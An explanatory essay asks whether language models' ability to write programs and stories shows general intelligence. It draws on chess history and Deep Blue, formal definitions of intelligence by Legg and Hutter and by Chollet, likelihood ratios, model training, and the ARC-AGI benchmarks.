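# Do machine-written code and stories show intelligence, or only that these tasks are easy for machines?

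## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as writing programs and stories. Machines now do both, and some readers prefer machine-written fiction to human work. Whether this shows that the machines are intelligent is a newer form of an old dispute. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test in which an interrogator types questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and a three-piece chess problem. The imagined respondent declines to write the sonnet ("I never could write poetry") but solves the chess problem.

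Real machines also mastered chess first. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. A language model is a program that its developers train to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training that rewards good answers. Today one such model can write both a routine that sorts a list of names and a sonnet. Most onlookers would think a person clever for doing any of these things, but it is less obvious what they should conclude about a machine that does them.

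### Task, skill, general intelligence, consciousness

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing tasks, skills and general intelligence. A task is a piece of work with some standard of success, such as winning a game, sorting a list or writing a poem about a bridge. A skill is reliably good performance on one kind of task, whether it comes from years of practice, an engineer's design or a very large memory. General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones, but the parties to the dispute disagree about what else it requires.

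Consciousness means that there is something it feels like to be a particular person or machine. Whether a machine is conscious does not need to be settled before asking what a working program is evidence of. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) responds to the objection that machines lack felt experience by arguing that the objection confuses consciousness with intelligence, and that the paper defines only intelligence.

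With people, it is often reasonable to infer general intelligence from one skill. Pothos and Widdows (2025) trace the psychology behind this inference in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*. In 1904 Charles Spearman explained differences in test scores by a general factor and competences specific to particular tasks. Louis Thurstone later preferred seven "primary mental abilities", and psychologists have since reconciled the two schemes by arranging the abilities in a hierarchy. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which shows in problems where prior knowledge helps little, from crystallized ability, which shows in tasks that depend mostly on knowledge, such as vocabulary tests. This distinction is important for language models, because a machine that has taken in a large library might do very well on crystallized tasks and poorly on fluid ones. All these findings come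 from testing people, and Deep Blue shows that a machine's abilities need not cluster as a person's do.

### What the answer owes to the definition

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The choice among them matters a great deal, as three examples show. For Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, intelligence was "the ability to solve hard problems". The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both AI researchers, wrote that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

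Deep Blue was intelligent by Minsky's definition if chess counts as a hard problem, which depends on whom it must be hard for. It was not intelligent by Woodrow's definition, because its engineers supplied its one skill and it had no means of acquiring another. The language model also meets Minsky's definition if "hard" is read generously. Whether it meets Woodrow's depends on whether the many capacities it acquired during training are enough, or whether it must also acquire new ones afterwards.

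Legg and Hutter's definition is the one with mathematics behind it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat an agent as anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and a numerical reward. They require that the rewards in any one environment add up to no more than 1. Write $V_\mu^\pi$ for the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. The agent's universal intelligence is then

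$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The formula is a kind of weighted average of the agent's success across $E$, the set of all environments of this kind that a computer could simulate. It multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight and adds up the results. The weight depends on $K(\mu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so success in simple environments counts most.

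A specialist scores very low on this measure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose chess, including the opponent, takes 1,000 bits to describe. Perfect play then adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score, a decimal with about three hundred zeros before the first nonzero digit. A crude learner that gains an extra 0.1 of reward in a single 20-bit environment adds about one ten-millionth, which is far more. Legg and Hutter accordingly rate Deep Blue's universal intelligence "very low", below that of a simple agent that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations.

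The definition's main limit, which Legg and Hutter acknowledge, is that no procedure can compute $K$ in general, so nobody can work out the exact score of a real machine. They leave practical tests to later work. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter defend them by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that defence. Someone who cares more about novels than about coin-guessing games could choose other weights and get another ranking. Finally, the score does not depend on how the agent produces its answers, so a machine that recalled them all would score the same as one that worked them out, if both earned the same rewards. Many people would say that this difference decides whether a machine is intelligent.

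Part of the argument is about how to define intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap the view that such a definition is never right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. It should stay reasonably close to ordinary use, be exact, help scientists find general laws, and be simple. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would have nothing to do with what anyone means by the word. Choosing a definition doesn't settle factual questions, such as whether a given model can write a program unlike any in its training data.

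### Evidence as a ratio

An observation favours one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence $E$ if hypothesis $H_1$ is true, divided by its probability if $H_2$ is true. A ratio of 1 means that the observation favors neither hypothesis. Our odds on $H_1$ against $H_2$ after the observation equal our odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

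In an example from a comment under the forum post *The Futility of Intelligence*, a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row and announces that he is a genius. If he has only luck, the chance of four wins is 1 in 16. If he is so able that he practically always wins, the chance is close to 1, so the likelihood ratio is about 16. Someone who began at even odds should now put the chance that he is that able at about 94%. Someone who thinks that only one general in a hundred is that able begins at 1 to 99, and the same evidence moves them to 16 to 99, or about 14%.

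The commenter then asks how anyone could tell whether the general's ability extends beyond battles. The ratio helps much less here, because "brilliant at battles" and "brilliant at everything" both make four wins nearly certain. The ratio between them is therefore about 1, and even forty wins would hardly change it. To tell them apart, one would have to watch him do something other than fight battles.

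Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov is not evidence that it had general intelligence. Nearly everyone has general intelligence and nearly everyone would lose to Kasparov, so the victory is, if anything, more probable for a machine designed only for chess. Writing both a sorting routine and a sonnet does rule out a machine with only one of those skills. It doesn't rule out the hypothesis that the machine has absorbed so much human writing that it can reproduce or lightly rework examples of either, which are plentiful in textbooks and anthologies. People disagree about how probable the performance is under that hypothesis, usually without giving a figure.

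Counting successes can also mislead. We can multiply the chances of the general winning each of his four battles by luck because luck in one does not carry over to the next. We cannot do the same for a thousand solved programming exercises if a single explanation, such as the answers being in the training data, would account for all of them.

### How a language model comes to write code and prose

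How likely a machine is to perform a task well without general intelligence depends partly on how it learned the task. Developers usually train a language model in three stages, and the last stage is very different for code than for fiction.

Developers first train the model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict text. They use a huge body of text that includes web pages, books and public program code. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the piece that did come next gets a higher probability. This stage covers both code and fiction. The model has to pick up regularities about loops and comparisons to predict the end of a sorting routine, and about plots and people to predict the end of a story. Whether it picks up anything deeper is part of the dispute.

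Next, people read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers fit a second program, a reward model, to those choices. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the chance that a reader prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. They also use this stage for both code and fiction, but rely on it more for fiction. *Writing-Zero* (2025) says such reward models are still the mainstream method for tasks without checkable answers, and *StoryAlign* (2026) mentions one collection of creative writing with 43,827 human-labelled pairs.

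The last stage takes its reward from automatic checks. *Writing-Zero* describes the simplest version, in which an answer earns +1 if it matches the known correct answer and −1 if it does not. For code, the training system can run the program and see whether it passes a set of tests. A task is verifiable if a machine can easily check its result in this way, which lets the model practise the task at a scale no team of human readers could match. *StoryAlign* attributes the breakthroughs in mathematics and programming largely to this kind of training. The same feedback is available after training to a coding agent, a language model that can write files, run programs, read the errors and try again. However, a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include.

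*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that code comes with automated feedback, while creative writing lacks ground-truth answers. Researchers therefore use a model to judge fiction. *POLARIS* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,388 pairs of prompts and stories from a hundred short-story anthologies. At each training step, a much stronger model scored the stories on 16 main dimensions of quality and 2 catch-all ones, and cited passages to support its scores. This makes it easy for models to practice fiction too, but the reward is another model's judgment, and there is no equivalent of a program crash to prove that judgment wrong.

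Chess is a closed domain, meaning that its rules, moves and goal are fully specified. A machine can also determine the result of every game. Programming is less closed. The language has exact rules and a program either passes its tests or fails them, but someone still has to decide what the program is for. Short-story writing has almost none of these features.

### Three views and five questions

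One view is that programming, like chess, is hard for people but tractable for machines, so when a machine succeeds at it we learn about the task but little about the machine. A second view, which the AI researcher François Chollet has done most to develop, is that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so no set of existing skills can demonstrate it. A third is that we accept competent performance across many fields as evidence of general intelligence in people and should do the same for machines. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, whose argument Erika Johnson reports for the university, take this view and conclude that current language models already qualify.

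The three views part on five questions:

- Does the difficulty of a task for people predict its difficulty for machines?
- When a model writes a working program, does it recall the program or work it out?
- What do stories and poems show, given that no automatic check can say whether they are good?
- Does skill at code and text come with other abilities, as it tends to in people, or does it stand alone as Deep Blue's chess did?
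- Is it fair to change the test after a machine has passed it?

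## The view that programming, like chess, is easy for machines

This view rests on a comparison with chess. For decades, many researchers took skilful chess as a sign of general intelligence, and then a machine that could do nothing else beat the world champion. Supporters of the view think something similar is now happening with code. How well the comparison holds depends on how the chess machine worked and which features of chess allowed it to work.

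### Why chess seemed to need intelligence

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon called chess "the intellectual game par excellence". They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, quotes the line and explains that the claim seemed plausible because people had long associated chess with intellectuals and genius, and treated skill at it as a strong indicator of general intelligence.

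The mathematician Claude Shannon was more guarded in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He chose chess partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. But he noted that most people think skilful play requires thinking, so a chess machine would force us either to admit that machines can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". People who hold the view in this section choose the second option, for programming as well as chess.

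In 1965, when the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was using for chess, he called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study *Drosophila*, the fruit fly, because it is cheap and breeds fast, and because much of what they learn from it holds for other animals. Chess was supposed to serve AI in the same way, and Kasparov has called it "a Drosophila of reasoning".

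John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", liked the comparison but not how his colleagues had used it. McCarthy (1989) complained in a draft that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. McCarthy (1997) repeated the complaint in *AI as Sport*, a month after Deep Blue's victory. If geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, he wrote, there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

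### How a machine plays chess

A chess program works on a game tree, in which each legal move branches from the current position to a new one, and the opponent's replies branch from there. Selmer Bringsjord, a computer scientist who built a story-writing program, estimates the size of this tree in *Chess is Too Easy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998). With about 32 options a turn, one move and one reply give about a thousand possibilities. A typical game has 40 such pairs, which give about $10^{120}$ possibilities. A machine that examined 100 million positions a second would need some $10^{104}$ years to examine them all.

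If a machine could search the whole tree of possible games, it would need only the rules of chess. It could start from the finished games, each a win, a loss or a draw, and work backwards to the best first move. That is why Bringsjord calls chess "remarkably easy" from a purely logical perspective. Real programs have to stop searching after a few moves, so they need some way to judge an unfinished game.

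Shannon proposed a scoring function, a formula that turns a position into a number. In compact notation, his example was

$$f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b+n) + p - 0.5w + 0.1m$$

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's, so a positive score favours White. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p cover kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, while w covers pawns in three kinds of weak formation and m covers available moves. If White has given up two pawns for a knight and has five more moves available than Black, the score is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. The king is worth 200 points only so that losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon took the piece values from ordinary chess lore and called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

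The program then has to combine the scores. Suppose White has two moves, Black has two replies to each, and the program looks no further. The scores below are invented.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a knight | Develop a bishop | +1 | +1 |
| Develop a knight | Push a pawn | +3 | +1 |
| Set a trap | Avoid the trap | −1 | −1 |
| Set a trap | Fall into the trap | +9 | −1 |

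The trap has the higher average score. However, Black chooses the reply, and a competent opponent will choose the one that is worst for White. The program therefore takes the minimum over Black's replies to each move, and then the maximum of those minima:

$$\max\{\min(1,3),\ \min(-1,9)\} = \max\{1,-1\} = 1$$

So White develops the knight. This procedure is called minimax. In a deeper tree, the program repeats it from the last positions back to the first, taking the minimum on Black's turns and the maximum on White's.

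The program did not need all four scores. Once it has found that the knight move guarantees +1 and that Black can answer the trap with −1, it can discard the trap without scoring Black's other reply. A score of +9 there would change nothing, because Black would not choose that reply. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, gives the same result as the full search with less work. The amount of work saved depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. With 32 options a turn, three turns for each side lead to $32^6$ positions, or about a billion. If the program always tries the best move first, it has to score only 65,535 of them. Real programs do not order moves that well, but good ones come fairly close and can look nearly twice as far ahead as they could without pruning.

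According to Ensmenger, the scoring function is the only part that takes much knowledge of chess. The rest is mechanical and improves with faster computers. Shannon had hoped for programs that would examine only promising lines, as masters do. By the mid-1970s nearly everyone had given up on such programs and relied on search.

### What Deep Blue did and could not do

Deep Blue ran this kind of search on a supercomputer with 480 chips that IBM had designed only for chess. Bringsjord says it examined more than 100 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives 200 million for Deep Blue and 2 for Kasparov.

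Even at 200 million positions a second, the machine can search almost none of the game tree. In three minutes, a usual allowance for one move in a serious game, it could score 36 billion positions. At 32 options a turn, that is enough to look about 7 turns ahead without pruning, counting both players' turns, and about 13 with perfect pruning. This suffices because most mistakes in chess do damage within a few moves, and a search that gets that far can detect it with a crude count of pieces. The human opponent cannot see to the end of the game either. Shannon cites an experiment by Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered 44 positions in all before choosing a move. A partial search can still give a position a good score when disaster follows just past the last move it examined. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

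Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling his AI students afterwards that computers would not challenge the best humans for many years. In the rematch in May 1997, Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, according to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025), an essay by a software entrepreneur.

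Even an expert can readily attribute a machine's random move to intelligence. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* reports that in the first game of the match, Deep Blue made a move so odd that Kasparov suspected a person had intervened. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, revealed long afterwards that a bug was responsible. The program had failed to settle on a best move and had played one at random.

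Deep Blue could not play draughts or recognise a face in a photograph. McCarthy gives an example closer to chess, the same game on a board 8 squares by 32. He argues that people would play almost as well as on a normal board, because they would divide it into regions and think about each one more or less separately. Programs like Deep Blue treated the position as a whole, and with so many more moves available at each turn they could not have searched deeply. McCarthy thought the builders had won by leaving out abilities that harder problems require. An early Soviet program, for example, could reject a move because a similar move had failed in a parallel position. Later programs lacked this ability, and by 1997 they were rejecting the same bad moves millions of times.

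### The argument from chess to code

The argument about programming generalises from this case. Its steps are:

1. Chess is hard for people, and people have to think in order to play it well.
2. A machine came to beat the best human player by a method with no general ability.
3. The method worked because chess has a formal notation, exact rules and results that a machine can check.
4. Programming has these features too.
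5. So a machine could write good programs without general intelligence, and its success at writing them does not imply that it has any.

Few people would dispute the first two steps, and the second has become more obvious since 1997. Kasparov notes that a chess app on a smartphone can now be stronger than Deep Blue. On this view, the surprise of 1997 showed that people are bad at chess. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* quotes LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, as saying on a podcast, "Chess. We suck." Newman points out that a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime, although each step is trivial. He recognises this as a version of Moravec's paradox, the claim that what is hard for people tends to be easy for computers, and vice versa.

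Machines have already taken over one skilled part of programming. The first programmers translated formulas by hand into the instructions of a particular computer. In the 1950s, compilers, which are programs that make such translations by fixed rules, began to take over this work, yet hardly anyone thinks that a compiler is intelligent.

The third step needs correcting, as the game of Go shows. Like chess, Go has a formal notation, exact rules and a checkable result, yet McCarthy wrote in 1997 that Go programs were weak. He put the number of possible moves at up to 361 in a Go position, compared with about 40 in chess. It is also much harder in Go to tell from a simple count who is ahead. So besides the three features in the premise, Deep Blue's method needed a fairly small number of options and a quick way to score an unfinished game.

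Machines did beat the best Go players about two decades later. They still searched, but they had learned from huge numbers of games how to judge positions, instead of relying on a formula that engineers had written. One successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It had to learn each game separately and could do nothing else. A defender of the argument can therefore restate the third step to say that wherever a machine can check results easily and practise a great deal, some narrow method is likely to succeed. This version fits programming better than the original does, because developers also train language models on code by rewarding them for writing programs that pass tests.

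The fourth step is true of only part of programming. The rules of chess define winning, but software developers spend much of their effort deciding what counts as success. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, ranks specifying goals among the toughest disciplines in the field. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Jason Gorman as saying that the hard part has always been "knowing exactly what to ask for".

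Some requirements are also hard to state in a form that a machine can check. The security firm Trail of Bits gives an example in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025). Cryptographic code must take the same time to run whatever its input, or an attacker could use small timing differences to work out a password. Most programming languages have no way to specify this. A program could return the right answer on every test and still leak the password.

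The boundary can move, though. Trail of Bits has extended a widely used set of compiler tools so that compilers can preserve constant timing, and Meyer wants to combine AI with formal methods of specification. Such advances make programming a little more like chess. For now, the fourth step holds well for an exercise with a complete set of tests, but rather badly for a project whose customer is not yet sure what the software should do.

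A more basic difficulty is that nobody could write programs by Deep Blue's method. A language model builds text from a stock of tens of thousands of pieces. With 50,000 to choose from, there are about $10^{47}$ ways to write the next ten pieces, which make up perhaps one line of code. Shannon estimated that chess has only about $10^{43}$ possible positions. A machine also can't score a half-written program by counting pieces, as it would a chess position, because a routine with its last line missing often won't run at all. A model that writes working code must therefore be very selective about what it tries, much as human chess players are. The comparison with chess doesn't show whether this selection comes from a vast stock of remembered patterns or from something closer to an understanding of what the program is for.

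The conclusion still follows in the modest form stated in the fifth step. To infer intelligence from the task alone, we would have to assume that any task that requires intelligence in a person also requires it in a machine. Deep Blue is a counterexample to that assumption. But the argument shows only that code could be written without general intelligence, not that today's models write it that way.

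The difference between chess and programming matters once we treat performance as evidence of intelligence rather than proof. A machine that plainly lacks general intelligence can play champion chess, but we have no such machine for programming as a whole. A compiler does one narrow part of the job. The strongest coding systems are language models, which also do many other things, and people disagree about whether they have general intelligence, so they cannot serve as examples of success without it.

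### The parallel argument for fiction

The argument does not apply to stories as it stands, because fiction has no exact rules and no result that a machine can check. Bringsjord called chess too easy and proposed storytelling as the better test. Explaining machine-written fiction in the same way requires two other premises. The first is that a language model trains on so many stories that it can recombine their plots, characters and turns of phrase without any wider ability. The second is that readers are tolerant, so such a recombination is often good enough.

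Shannon's paper contains an early version of the second premise. He wrote that solutions to tasks such as translating a text or orchestrating a melody are "not merely right or wrong" but range from the best to the worst, and that we might be satisfied with a good one. A story can still be good despite a flat sentence or a borrowed plot, whereas one blunder can lose a game of chess and one wrong character can stop a program from running.

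Readers may also supply some of the meaning themselves. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". Kasparov's reaction to the random move suggests that experts can be fooled too.

Tolerance may explain why readers accept a machine's story, but not why some prefer it to a person's, since human authors benefit from the same tolerance. The premise about examples also has a gap, because human novelists learn from other people's books too. We therefore cannot tell from the size of the training data what a model does with it.

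There is also no fiction-writing equivalent of Deep Blue, a machine that writes as well as the best authors but has no general ability. The closest example in Bringsjord's article is his own program, Brutus.1, which wrote very short stories about betrayal using some facts about university life and a mathematical definition of betrayal that its builders had supplied. Brutus.1 shows that a narrow program can produce a readable story, but its stories are far from fiction that readers choose over human work.

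### One game and many tasks

The most serious objection to comparing programming with chess is that the chess machine lacked the range of a language model. IBM built Deep Blue for one game, and a grandmaster advised its programmers. Language models learned to sort lists and write sonnets from training on text, without being built for either task, although developers often trained each ability further. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that ChatGPT astonished people when it appeared because it could write essays, poems and rap lyrics, imitate famous authors, do students' homework and produce convincing peer reviews of scientific papers.

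Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, goes further in his reply to LeCun, describing both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He means that such a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This does not show how much a particular model has learned, or whether its skill at code amounts to more than many separate tricks.

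Defenders of the comparison can use this to argue that a language model is less like one Deep Blue than like thousands of them, each covering a kind of task with plenty of examples in the training data. Newman comes close to this view in his essay, where he writes that more problems are "starting to look like chess". He thinks that models have caught up with people on tests such as the bar exam without being obviously better at judgement. In his view, they make up for it by working quickly through thousands of steps of reasoning and by memorising huge libraries of facts and patterns.

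But Newman doesn't conclude that the ease of programming for machines fully explains the models' success at it. Even in chess, he points out, programs became far better than people only after programmers added neural networks, which gave them something like judgement. He isn't sure whether language models made one leap of that kind, which developers have been exploiting at larger scale ever since, or whether the models' judgement is still improving.

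The two accounts predict different results on tasks with few or no examples in the training data. McCarthy's wide board is such a test for chess. A similar test for code might use a programming language with unfamiliar rules. A model with only separate narrow skills should do badly on it, even if it can write many ordinary programs, whereas a good human programmer would mostly need time to read the manual.

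## The view that intelligence is learning new skills, not having them

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much it has practised. A good programmer who needs only a manual to start working in an unfamiliar language shows intelligence in this sense. By this definition, a working program or a readable story is weak evidence of intelligence until we know how much prior knowledge and practice went into it.

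### Two ways to buy a skill

Chollet argues that developers can raise a machine's skill at a given task as much as they like without making it any better at unfamiliar ones. They can build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or give the machine so much practice that it has already encountered something close to every situation it will face.

His example of the second way is a program that stores each situation it encounters with the right response. For a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and gives that response. It never becomes better at handling anything unusual, but with unlimited examples it could master any video game. In 2019 Chollet thought the neural networks of the time worked in much the same way. One of them, OpenAI Five, had beaten top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI opening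 it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

People cannot simply be given skill on this scale. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other tasks. Chollet thinks this is why we can infer intelligence from skill in people but not in machines. He makes one exception, for a task that itself consists of learning a broad range of new skills.

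### The formula and two learners

Without its finer points, Chollet's measure is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks}\left[\text{value} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is how well the system ends up doing it. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before it practises, and experience is the relevant information that practice offers it. Chollet measures both against the shortest program that would do the task well enough. Priors of 0.2 mean the system starts with a fifth of what that program contains. Information counts towards experience only if it is new to the system, so information the system fails to take in counts again when it is repeated.

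Generalization difficulty measures how far the test differs from the practice. In Chollet's illustration, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The test includes −0.1, which is labeled "true", so the rule fails. A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Generalization difficulty is the share of a good solution that the system still lacks when it has the simplest rule that fits the practice and everything it started with.

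Suppose two learners both reach a score of 90% on an unfamiliar kind of problem, one after 100 practice problems and the other after 10,000. Each problem offers them, on average, new information worth 0.8% of the solution. The table also includes a program whose developers built in 95% of the solution. All the numbers are invented, and the value of the task is 1.

| Learner | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
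|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner, 100 problems | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Slow learner, 10,000 problems | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.006 |
| Program with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

An ordinary test would rate all three equally. On Chollet's measure, the quick learner is about 80 times as intelligent as the slow one and ten times as intelligent as the program. The program scores lower than the quick learner, even though it needed hardly any practice, because it had so little left to work out. If its developers had built in the whole solution, generalization difficulty would be zero, and the program would score zero however well it performed.

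Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real machine, because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests, and he accepts that other definitions may be valid for other purposes. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible environments. In his view, people are themselves specialists. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. He therefore wants to compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people.

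*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Even this weaker claim makes the speed of learning relevant as evidence of intelligence.

### Two students of competitive programming

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, applied a similar idea to programming in November 2025. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed why models did so well on hard tests yet made baffling mistakes in ordinary work. He gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first.

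He then described two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve problems against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel chose the student with 100 hours. Sutskever agreed and said, "The models are much more like the first student, but even more." He explained that developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

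Doing well in contests after 100 hours of practice is much stronger evidence of unusual general ability than doing equally well after 10,000, because the likelihood ratio is higher. A student who practises for 10,000 hours will probably do well with or without such ability, but one who practises for only 100 hours probably won't do well without it.

However, the talented student did not start from nothing. Patel asked what that student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever said only that some people have "it". Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, is often compared to childhood or to evolution. When Patel raised both comparisons, Sutskever saw some similarity in each. But he said that a fifteen-year-old has met only a tiny fraction of that data and knows much less than a model, yet somehow knows it more deeply. This is a leading researcher's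 impression of the models of 2025, and he offered no measurement to support it.

### Does it matter how long the learning took?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), hold that current language models already have general intelligence, and they reject efficient learning as a requirement for it. A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in one year. If we want to know what a system can do now, its history seems irrelevant.

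For a fixed task this is right, and Chollet agrees that performance is a perfectly good measure when all we want from a machine is that task. But if the two masters both had to take up a game they had never seen, most of us would expect the one who learned chess in a year to pick it up faster. Efficiency matters when the task is new, because past practice helps less and the system has to learn on the spot. A company whose software is unlike anything published cannot give a programmer 10,000 practice problems before the work begins.

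Chen and colleagues' side can also answer that a language model learns in two ways. During training it needs many examples of a concept, but once trained it may be able to pick up a new concept from a few examples in the text it is given. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* describes this as a common claim. If it is true, we could regard training as the model's counterpart to evolution and schooling, and measure its learning only from when it meets the new task. The essay also asks whether learning to drive in a few dozen hours, finding the rule in a puzzle from two examples and settling into a new job all use the same skill. If they do not, a machine could learn quickly in one respect and slowly in another.

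### Puzzles and games made to be unfamiliar

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The puzzles use no words and require only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist, that small numbers of them can be compared, and that some things are inside others.

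In one puzzle, each example shows an input grid containing a red object and a blue object, and an output grid in which the red object has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The test-taker studies the examples, then must draw the output for a new input grid with every cell correct. Each puzzle has its own rule and only about three examples, so a machine cannot learn the rule by seeing it thousands of times.

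The test stayed hard for machines for five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by a brute-force search through possible programs. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says that language models still do poorly if they answer without first reasoning at length. Models that reason first began to succeed in late 2024. In 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

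The foundation believes that part of this success came from practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzle data uses numbers for colours, and the model correctly took 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colours. ARC puzzles must have been in the model's training data, but this does not show how much they raised its score.

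ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few keys to press or cells to click. Models are told that they are playing a game and should try to win, but they have to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The private games used for scoring mostly have different mechanics from the 25 that anyone can play online.

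If a representative human player completes a level in $h$ moves and the machine takes $a$, the machine scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a limit. A machine that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking does not lower the score, because only moves in the game count. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from before the release, the foundation equated this efficiency in moves with learning efficiency.

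The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games makes the human standard sound more demanding than it is. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished. The 100% figure therefore means that some people can finish each game, though a typical person might not finish them all. The number $h$ also comes only from people who completed the level.

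The count of moves also covers only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because it includes experience within the game but not experience from training. The test is a good measure of intelligence as he defines it only if training has not prepared the machine for games like these.

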